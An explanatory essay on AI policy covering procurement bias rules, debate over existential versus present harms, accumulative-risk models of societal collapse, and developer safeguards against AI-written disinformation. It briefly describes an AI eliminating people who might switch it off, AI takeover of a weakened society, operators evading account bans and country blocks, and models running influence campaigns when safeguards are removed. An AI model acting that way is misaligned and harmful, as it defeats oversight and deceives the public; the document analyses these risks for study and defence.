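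By late 2026, agencies were applying the policy differently. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

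The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that required compliance with both principles and supplied standard contract language, which individual branches could adapt.

The misinformation instruction has taken longer to carry out. NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) in August 2026. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for superintelligence).

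The government still judged content under these policies, but it changed which falsehoods and biases it treated as a problem. A chatbot's false answer is misinformation even if a contract doesn't use that word, so the requirement to be truthful covers some of the same material that NIST was to stop mentioning under the Action Plan. This supports the premise that content rules depend on contested values. It is also a practical argument for keeping tests for biological weapons out of the same documents, where a dispute over the word "misinformation" could delay or discredit them. But separation can make the contested part easier to abandon, which is close to what Birtwistle feared in Britain.

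### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics believe that attention to catastrophic risk has already come at the expense of people AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) argues that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's discussions of AI prioritised speculative catastrophes and drew attention away from discrimination, exploited labour and environmental damage.

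An agenda dominated by catastrophic risk does not prove that the topic distracts from other harms, because those harms might have received no more attention otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics attribute to it, such as increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible, particularly when people discuss only imaginary future systems and play down current harms.

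Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. Their article in the journal *PNAS* reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants from the United States.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

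The researchers assigned people to read five headlines and opening passages about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the headlines about existential risk had distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen.

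| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change compared with control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

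A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few differences will look significant by chance. Only the rise in Study 1 meets the usual standard of 0.05.

The only fall was in the perceived impact of immediate risks. It narrowly misses that standard, but it deserves attention because the critics predicted it. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate all the statements about immediate risks instead of just one. The unadjusted figures from Study 3 imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

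The headlines did increase concern about existential risk, raising participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in Study 3 considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential risk involves the end of humanity. Some may have rated its impact lower because they doubted it would happen.

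Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Five headlines cannot reproduce years of news coverage, and participants came from an online survey service. Within those limits, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

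Money and staff differ from public concern, because a grant for research on biological weapons cannot also pay for research on deepfakes. Public concern may influence how institutions allocate money and staff, but it does not determine it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would track budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and compare institutions that took it up with similar ones that did not.

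The government decisions since 2025 only weakly support the charge. Kyle warned that AI models themselves might pose risks, but he justified the institute's new focus mainly by national security and crime. The US Action Plan cited free speech as its reason for dropping misinformation as a concern. A government can therefore drop a societal harm for reasons that have little to do with extinction. These decisions don't refute the charge against the 2023 summit, whose agenda is closer to what Domínguez Hernández and colleagues criticized.

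### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the quarrel persists partly because people use "near-term" and "long-term" for several distinctions at once. They separate four:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is today's AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether the effects are immediate or far in the future.
- Certainty: how well people understand the problem.
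- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

Each is a matter of degree, and a harm can be near one end on one dimension and near the other end on the next. Applying the scheme to four harms from AI shows how poorly some of them fit into two groups:

| Harm | Capabilities needed | Timing of the impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a real person | Current | Immediate, possibly lifelong for the victim | Well documented | Severe for each victim |
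| Gradual loss of trust in public information | Current | Years or decades | Disputed | Potentially a whole society |
| An epidemic started with a model's help | Current or somewhat stronger | Days to years | No known case | Thousands to millions of deaths |
| AI systems taking power for good | Much more advanced | Permanent | Speculative | All of humanity |

The contrast between the table's first and last rows best supports the argument for separation. Loss of trust is harder to classify, because current systems could cause it but its effects might be large and lasting. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions when one camp studies present harms and the other studies future AI.

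The two-way split also leads people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon to argue against Nick Bostrom's warnings. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. They recommend that researchers state whether they mean advanced systems or distant effects, and explain the beliefs behind their priorities.

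Laws need sharp lines, unlike the research Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about, because a company must know whether a duty applies to it. But different duties can have different triggers. The possible extent of the damage could determine how much testing a model needs before release, while a duty to help victims could begin with a single abusive image. A company would then owe both duties for the same model, without anyone first having to decide whether the model was a societal or a catastrophic problem.

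## How societal harms could add up to a catastrophe

Separate duties for small and large harms are enough only if the small harms stay small. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that they might not, and distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

A decisive risk is the possibility that one sudden, large-scale event causes such a catastrophe. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes over the world's resources to do this and eliminates people because they might switch it off.

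An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until one more shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, since one emission of greenhouse gas does almost nothing but the total can alter the climate irreversibly. The collapse does not require a superintelligence, because many ordinary AI systems can each disrupt part of society, and these disruptions can spread and reinforce one another. The last shock may be modest, and a law about single incidents could easily cover that shock but not the disruptions before it.

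*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, uses the same distinction. It lists the erosion of public knowledge as an accumulative risk, alongside mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario called "Perfect Storm MISTER", after the initials of its problems. By 2040, AI runs much of daily life, and five problems have grown worse side by side:

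- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: hackers use household devices to attack power grids, private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people cannot tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: people change their behaviour because somebody might be watching.
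- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling discourage dissent.

The collapse then happens in stages:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
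3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which hampers efforts to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the strain and affect hospitals and communication networks.
5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Disinformation makes recovery from this collapse harder but does not start it. The scenario leaves unclear how much the earlier damage matters, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A shock that a healthy society could easily survive would have been a better illustration.

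The final stage is the least convincing. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

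Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the scenario. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative catastrophe less plausible than the decisive kind. This supports studying both, but it does not show that either is likely.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a group of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, a paper from the University of Oxford, breaks the argument for an AI polycrisis into three claims:

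1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately.
3. The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

If H is the amount of harm, the second claim means that for two harms, A and B,

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

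Suppose disinformation alone would do 10 units of damage and unemployment alone would do 20, but the two together would do 50. Their interaction accounts for the extra 20.

Bales expects such interactions mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. This could happen in four ways:

- Inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from people whom inequality has alienated, and the conflict weakens the state.
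- Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, for example, Britain's health services had little spare capacity.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation leaves people with false beliefs or makes them distrust accurate sources, so they struggle to agree on what the problems are.

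Harms can also form a loop. Disinformation might make a society work less well, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. Bales is most concerned about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. If a loop starts with 10 units of harm and each round adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 20. If each round adds 90% as much, the total approaches 100, and if each adds just as much, it grows without limit.

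Bales claims that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study, but not that one is inevitable or even more likely than not. Bales also does not think the paper establishes a need for countermeasures. Bales compares this to the work of NASA engineers, who study how a space mission could fail without having to prove that it will.

The argument also depends on Bales's assumptions that, at first, power remains spread among many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Bales largely leaves out the ways AI could help, such as improving defences against hacking, to focus on cases that go badly. A forecast based on the model would have to include those benefits.

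Even if each claim is plausible, all three together may be unlikely. Someone might give the first claim a 90% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 1% chance if both are true. They would then put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.45%. These figures are invented, but a risk of that size to humanity's entire future would still justify the research Bales asks for.

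### A small model of resilience

Both arguments depend on what happens to a society's powers of recovery as it weakens. Imagine a society that starts with 100 units of resilience, loses three a year and regains two. If R is its resilience this year, next year it will have

R − 3 + 2

It has 50 units left after 50 years and none after 100. Now suppose that recovery weakens as resilience falls, so that a society with half its resilience can repair only half as much. Next year's resilience is then

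R − 3 + 2 × R/100

The first year is the same as before, but the society collapses in year 56. Alternatively, people might respond to trouble by putting more effort into repairs, and regain one extra unit a year for every 20 units missing:

R − 3 + 2 + (100 − R)/20

In this case resilience settles at 80, where the society regains three units a year and loses three.

| Recovery | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Outcome |
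|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at two units | 90 | 75 | 50 | Collapse after 100 years |
| Weakens as resilience falls | 89 | 68 | 15 | Collapse in year 56 |
| Strengthens as resilience falls | 92 | 86 | 82 | Settles at 80 |

This society collapses because its losses are assumed to exceed its recovery every year for a century. It would collapse even if recovery stayed at two, but it collapses sooner if recovery weakens.

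It can determine the outcome in a healthier society, however. Suppose the annual loss is still three units, but a society at full strength can regain four. A shock then removes 30 units. If recovery stays at four, the society gains one unit a year and recovers fully after 30 years. If recovery weakens in proportion to resilience, the society regains only 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 units in the first year. This is less than it loses, so it keeps declining and reaches zero in about 70 years. After a shock of 20 units, it would regain 3.2 units in the first year and eventually recover fully. The tipping point is at 75 units, where recovery equals loss.

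### Three routes from disinformation to catastrophe

People often merge three different claims about how disinformation could lead to a catastrophe, although each needs its own evidence.

Disinformation could cause the catastrophe directly. For instance, a faked report of a missile launch might start a nuclear war, but it would have to reach people who can do enormous damage and convince them before anyone checked it. Nothing close to this has happened with generated content. The evidence about mass audiences is not alarming either, since most known campaigns got little attention and hidden persuasion by an everyday chatbot barely changed opinions. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

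Disinformation could instead prevent a society from responding to another danger, such as an epidemic. It would not have to convince most people, because a delay might be enough. If infections double every five days, 20 days of argument about whether an outbreak is real would allow 2⁴ = 16 times as many infections before anyone acts.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, explains why such arguments could become more common. Courts, banks and newsrooms have long relied on evidence that was hard to fake, such as a familiar voice or a convincing document. Now that faking it is easy, they have to spend more on checking, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". People may believe convincing fakes, or refuse to believe anything. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums to criminals after a video meeting with fabricated versions of senior colleagues.

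That fraud shows that a fake can get past an organisation's normal checks, but it does not show that fakes have delayed a government's response to an emergency. Ferrara also selected cases to illustrate different mechanisms, so they do not show how common the problem is. This route is the most plausible of the three because it requires disinformation to do the least, but the evidence for it is indirect.

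People or AI systems could also use persuasion to seize power. Bales describes how a small group with better access to AI, autonomous weapons and surveillance might seize power while disinformation made it harder for existing institutions to stop them. A society already in crisis might also be easier for an AI system to take over, especially if people had handed most important decisions to AI. Bales presents this as support for existing arguments about AI takeover, not as an independent argument.

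Experiments on ordinary voters are a poor test of whether AI persuasion could help someone carry out a coup. A coup may depend on a few generals, judges or engineers, and a plotter could spend months on each of them or impersonate a superior. But these people also have colleagues to consult and strong reasons to resist. The experiments did not test whether a model could persuade officials to betray their duties, so there is little evidence either way. A plotter would probably also need more than persuasion, such as control of weapons or computer systems.

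### Whether societies adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would let their society fall apart without resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects such resistance to slow, redirect or even reverse the spread of AI in some places, though it could also lead to violent conflict.

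The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But she expects a society to become less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate. Archaeologists have found evidence both for and against this assumption.

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions to identify 154 population declines over 30,000 years. Populations that had more frequent declines better withstood and recovered from later ones, which fits the version of the model in which recovery gets stronger. But the median decline lasted 98 years, so this is limited comfort. Radiocarbon dates also indicate only roughly how active a population was, and they don't show whether its institutions survived.

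Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, found signs that farming communities in what is now the southwestern United States were becoming less able to recover from disturbances. They used tree rings in old building timber to count how many trees people had felled each year between about 500 and 1300. Before four of the five major transformations, felling took longer to return to normal after a disturbance.

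The method relies on a simple relationship. Suppose each year's deviation from normal equals the previous year's deviation multiplied by a, plus a new random disturbance. If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one year. If a is 0.9, it takes between six and seven years to fall by half. The fluctuations also get larger, because their variance is proportional to

1/(1 − a²)

This is about four times as large when a is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. A society that is losing resilience should therefore show both slower recoveries and bigger swings.

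The exception was the most dramatic case, when the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. Either there was no warning or the data for that period were too sparse to reveal one. In the other transformations, beliefs, buildings and settlements changed, but people kept living in the region.

The two studies may be compatible. Repeated trouble could make a population hardier over thousands of years while a particular way of life becomes fragile within decades. Neither study covers a society much like a modern one with AI, but together they show that a society's ability to recover can weaken, though this is far from inevitable.

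### Past panics and stories that fit everything

Society survived novels, radio and television, although earlier generations feared that they would ruin it. That record is a good reason to doubt predictions that a new medium will destroy civilisation, but only a society that has survived can cite it. Jedlička warns against assuming that humanity will be as lucky with AI that is more intelligent than people.

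A new medium can also do great damage to a society that survives it. Printing spread the ideas of the Reformation, and Jedlička thinks it plausibly contributed to the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Europe eventually recovered, so printing may have contributed to a catastrophe, but not a permanent one.

A more damaging objection is that almost any problem can be described as building toward a catastrophe. Most social problems reduce trust or cost money, and any later disaster could count as the final shock. Even a long period of calm could be explained as a gradual loss of resilience. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers, found that systemic risks "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden events". But the reviewers aimed only to describe the literature and did not judge whether the risks were plausible, so the finding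 mainly shows how researchers write about them.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and helps people decide what to monitor. This reply is incomplete, because adding connections to a theory does not improve it unless some observation could count against it. Faster recovery after repeated shocks would count against her model.

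Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to identify the thresholds beyond which a society could no longer recover. In the resilience model, the three versions of the society differ by only three units after ten years, although one will collapse in year 56 and another never will. Real measures of trust or state capacity are much less precise than that. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, another study of the American Southwest, notes that researchers have rarely looked for warning signs in societies.

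### Telling accumulation from ordinary harm

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, accept that gradual harm is hard to see, attribute and measure, but do not take this as evidence that there is no harm. They also warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself, since AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the chatbot, or both. Researchers therefore need to specify which harm they are looking for and compare similar people over time.

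The same applies to whole societies. A rising number of incidents would not demonstrate accumulation, because a society can suffer more harm and still repair it. The speed and completeness of recovery would be more informative:

| Measurement | Ordinary, recoverable harm | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time for trust to return after similar fakes | Stays the same or gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Level of trust after recovery | Returns to the old level | Ends lower each time |
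| Damage when two harms coincide | About the sum of the two | Much more than the sum |
| Recovery in places with more exposure to AI-related harm | Similar to comparable places | Increasingly slow compared with them |

Suppose trust in the counting of votes falls by ten points after a convincing fake and returns within three months. If trust takes six months and then a year to return after similar fakes in later elections, recovery is slowing. The comparison between places is necessary because the slowdown might have causes unrelated to AI, such as a recession or a real scandal.

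Detecting such a trend takes a lot of data. Scheffer and colleagues had eight centuries of annual records. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so an annual survey would have produced only about four results since then. A weekly survey would have produced around 200, but it would still cover only a few major shocks.

Work on broader measures has begun. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is, how well it can cope with an immediate shock and how well it can adapt over time. They tested the indicators on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard or comparable scores for other countries. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies that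 deploy AI agents, using Microsoft's public documents as a test case.

Gandhi and colleagues' framework assesses a country at a single point in time, so one assessment cannot show whether harms are accumulating. Repeating it every year would let researchers compare a country with its own earlier results, without needing an agreed standard. The prototype also does not cover disinformation, so researchers would have to add measures of trust and of how quickly accurate information reaches people in an emergency.

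## What model developers do: training, filters, rules and monitoring

A society has less to recover from if AI companies stop some falsehoods before anyone publishes them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for twelve short articles for the website of the *Wexbridge Courier*, a local newspaper that does not exist. Eleven cover events like a burst water main and a school concert, to make the site look genuine. The twelfth reports that residents are furious about a secret land deal made by a councillor who is standing for re-election. The man has invented both the deal and the residents.

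The company that runs the chatbot has several chances to stop him, with different information each time:

| Defence | What the company can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Subjects the model could learn about | Who will use the model, and why |
| Training on preferred behaviour | Typical requests, with good and bad answers | A false or missing explanation of the user's purpose |
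| Written rules | Kinds of misuse the company has foreseen | Facts outside the conversation |
| Checks on requests and answers | Suspicious wording | Intentions that the wording does not reveal |
| Account monitoring | Patterns over weeks, links between accounts | One-off requests, work done with other models |
| Bans | Accounts it has already caught | The same person with a new account |

### Training data and preferred behaviour

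A developer can first intervene before the man types anything, by removing documents from a model's training text or by trying to make a finished model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. Neither would do much about the *Courier*. The model writes convincing local news because it learned from real local news, and without that material it would know less and write worse. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that abilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular documents and hard to remove without side effects. Even reliable unlearning would take an ability away from every user, whatever their reasons for wanting it.

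Training on preferred behaviour is more selective, because the model learns to treat requests differently. If the man says he wants to ruin a councillor with an invented scandal, a well-trained model will probably decline. If he doesn't state his aims, the model has to judge them from the conversation alone. Wybitul sees this as a basic weakness of safety training, since the model must infer who is asking and why from text that the user can fake. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues more generally that such training instils shallow habits rather than the ability to reason through conflicts between being helpful and avoiding harm.

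### Why fake news is harder to refuse than weapons instructions

Working instructions for producing a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asked for them, and an expert could recognise the danger from the text alone. The twelve articles contain nothing comparable. Someone starting a real newspaper, a novelist, a web designer filling an empty page or a teacher preparing a lesson on checking sources could use exactly the same text as sample stories without harming anybody.

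The harm comes from what the man intends and what he does afterwards. He attributes the articles to invented reporters, and he may do the same in dozens of towns. A model that writes a few stories in one conversation cannot detect this.

The model could at least check whether the land deal is real, which sometimes produces useful evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that when a Malaysian operation had Claude write allegations against named people, the model's own research found nothing to support them. But a small town's land deals may never appear online, and honest reporters also write about things nobody has published yet.

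The contrast with weapons is a matter of degree. A basic question about viruses and the immune system could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Wybitul takes his main example from this area. But few people need the most dangerous details of virology, while a great many write about local events and politics.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave each rule a level of authority. Developers and users could change many of the defaults, but nobody could override a rule at the top level, called "root". The root rules prohibited help with biological weapons and political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group.

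In OpenAI's examples, the model should not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a general audience. In another example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The Spec does not allow a flat refusal, but the model should give him general arguments for the opponent rather than tailor them to him, because someone else could pretend to be him to get material for manipulating him.

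These rules are hard to apply to the *Courier* articles. A whole town is arguably a general audience, so the rule on targeting might not cover the land-deal story. OpenAI also ruled out large-scale manipulation, and its separate usage policies prohibited political campaigning, including mass political messaging. But one conversation doesn't show how many others the man has had. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its rule on rewriting text that a user supplies. Because the model often lacks the context to judge misuse, OpenAI left extra precautions, such as monitoring for unusual activity, to other systems.

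In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

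A better grasp of the man's intent would not by itself protect the councillor, because the man intends to deceive people. Harm minimisation is the more relevant value, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. The new Spec also includes guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories as context. This could help if the man had asked for biographies of invented reporters the week before, but the model would still have only the information he had given it.

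In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the most serious prohibitions were unchanged and the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model does not learn from them how to handle difficult cases. Requests like the one for the *Courier* articles are difficult because the same text would serve both the most plausible innocent purpose and the malicious one.

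### Anthropic's move away from a blanket ban

An earlier Anthropic policy prohibited customers from using its products for lobbying or to promote any candidate, party, issue or position. Anthropic reconsidered these broad restrictions after users said the rules also got in the way of legitimate work such as policy research.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes narrower rules that prohibit using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or spread misleading information about how to vote. The rules now allow people to produce ordinary campaign material. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who enters text, including people who reach Claude through another company's product.

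The change is fairer to honest campaigners but makes the rules harder to enforce. Software can usually recognise campaign material from its wording, which was enough for the old ban. To apply the new rule, Anthropic has to find out whether the campaign is deceptive. The land-deal story breaks the current rules, but only someone who knows that the deal never happened or that the *Courier* is fake can tell.

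### How rare misuse defeats an accurate filter

Companies also run classifiers, programs that estimate whether a request or an answer breaks the rules. A classifier can check every conversation, which no human team could do, but even an accurate one raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare.

Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

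| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged requests that are malicious is

95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one flagged request in 100 is malicious, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time. At two minutes per flagged request, an employee would need about 336 hours to review those from a million requests. Blocking every flagged request would be cheaper for the company but would turn away 9,999 innocent people.

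Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let h be the average harm from a malicious request and c the cost of refusing an innocent one. Blocking does more good than harm if

95 × h > 9,999 × c

which means that h must be more than about 105 times c. If a needless refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the average malicious request would have to do more than $105 of damage. A fake article that 50 people read may well do less than that. Help with starting an epidemic could do so much more that the company should accept far more false alarms. The calculation assumes that a malicious user gives up after a refusal, which makes blocking look better than it is, particularly for fake news that another model could write.

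A better classifier would help, but for half of its alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one innocent request in 10,500. That is hardly possible when an innocent request and a malicious one may use identical words. For borderline cases, Wybitul proposes the milder response of letting the model finish its answer while the system keeps a more detailed record for later review.

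### What account monitoring adds

Alarms become much more informative when a company counts them by account. The classifier above will raise one false alarm, on average, for an ordinary user who makes 100 requests. If false alarms are independent, the chance that this user triggers ten or more is less than one in ten million. A propagandist who makes 100 malicious requests will trigger about 95 alarms.

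In practice, alarms are not independent, because a satirist who writes spoof news every day may trigger them constantly. A person therefore still has to review flagged accounts, but far fewer of them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that if a developer reliably identifies people who keep producing prohibited content and limits only their access, most other users will hardly notice.

Investigators can also see how an account is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request invented stories in fixed batches. The batches and the program's name left little doubt that the stories were fabricated, though a single one might have passed for ordinary political news.

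The accounts had produced at least 300 false stories by the time Anthropic banned them. Anthropic expected whoever ran them to try again with new accounts, so it built ways to detect the same pattern of behaviour. A banned operator loses time and may need another telephone number. Three Iranian state-aligned operators used foreign numbers and software that hid their location to get past Anthropic's block on their country. Anthropic also shares identifying details with other companies, which can make it harder for an operator to move the work elsewhere.

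Monitoring is much less useful against someone who makes only a few requests. The man behind the *Courier* could get his twelve articles in an afternoon and never return, leaving no pattern to find. He would usually do less damage than a large operation, but a single false story can matter if it appears just before a close local election. He might also use an app that another company has built on the model. OpenAI notes that a model used this way cannot detect whether a separate user is behind the developer's messages.

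### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A model that refused every request would never help a propagandist, but it would be useless to everyone else, so developers try to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. In February 2025, OpenAI added a commitment to "intellectual freedom" to its Model Spec and tried to list every reason a model should refuse, partly to keep the model from refusing for other reasons.

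In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to get misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. The combined score does not show whether Sonnet's error was a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

These are excellent results, but 300 requests are too few to rule out a problem that would matter in a large service. A model that needlessly refused 1% of legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 300. In the filter example, the same 1% affected 9,999 people. The test also provides little evidence about requests that could be either harmful or legitimate, because each request in it belonged to one group or the other.

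The models did worse in longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. If Opus failed at that rate on each attempt, someone who tried 20 times could expect about one success. Anthropic adds monitoring and instructions when it releases a model, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be lower.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a person directing each step. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

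*SpecEval* (2025) reports how well 16 models from six companies followed published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, averaging 84% on Anthropic's rules, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. In these comparisons, a model from the same company judged the answers, so the scores show how consistent a company's rules, model and judge are with one another. This is useful, but it isn't an independent assessment. Both companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones.

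### Models that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights loses every defence that depends on its own service. The man behind the *Courier* could run the model on his own computer, where the company could not apply a classifier, record his requests or ban his account. The company could still set conditions in a licence, but it would be unlikely to find out if he broke them.

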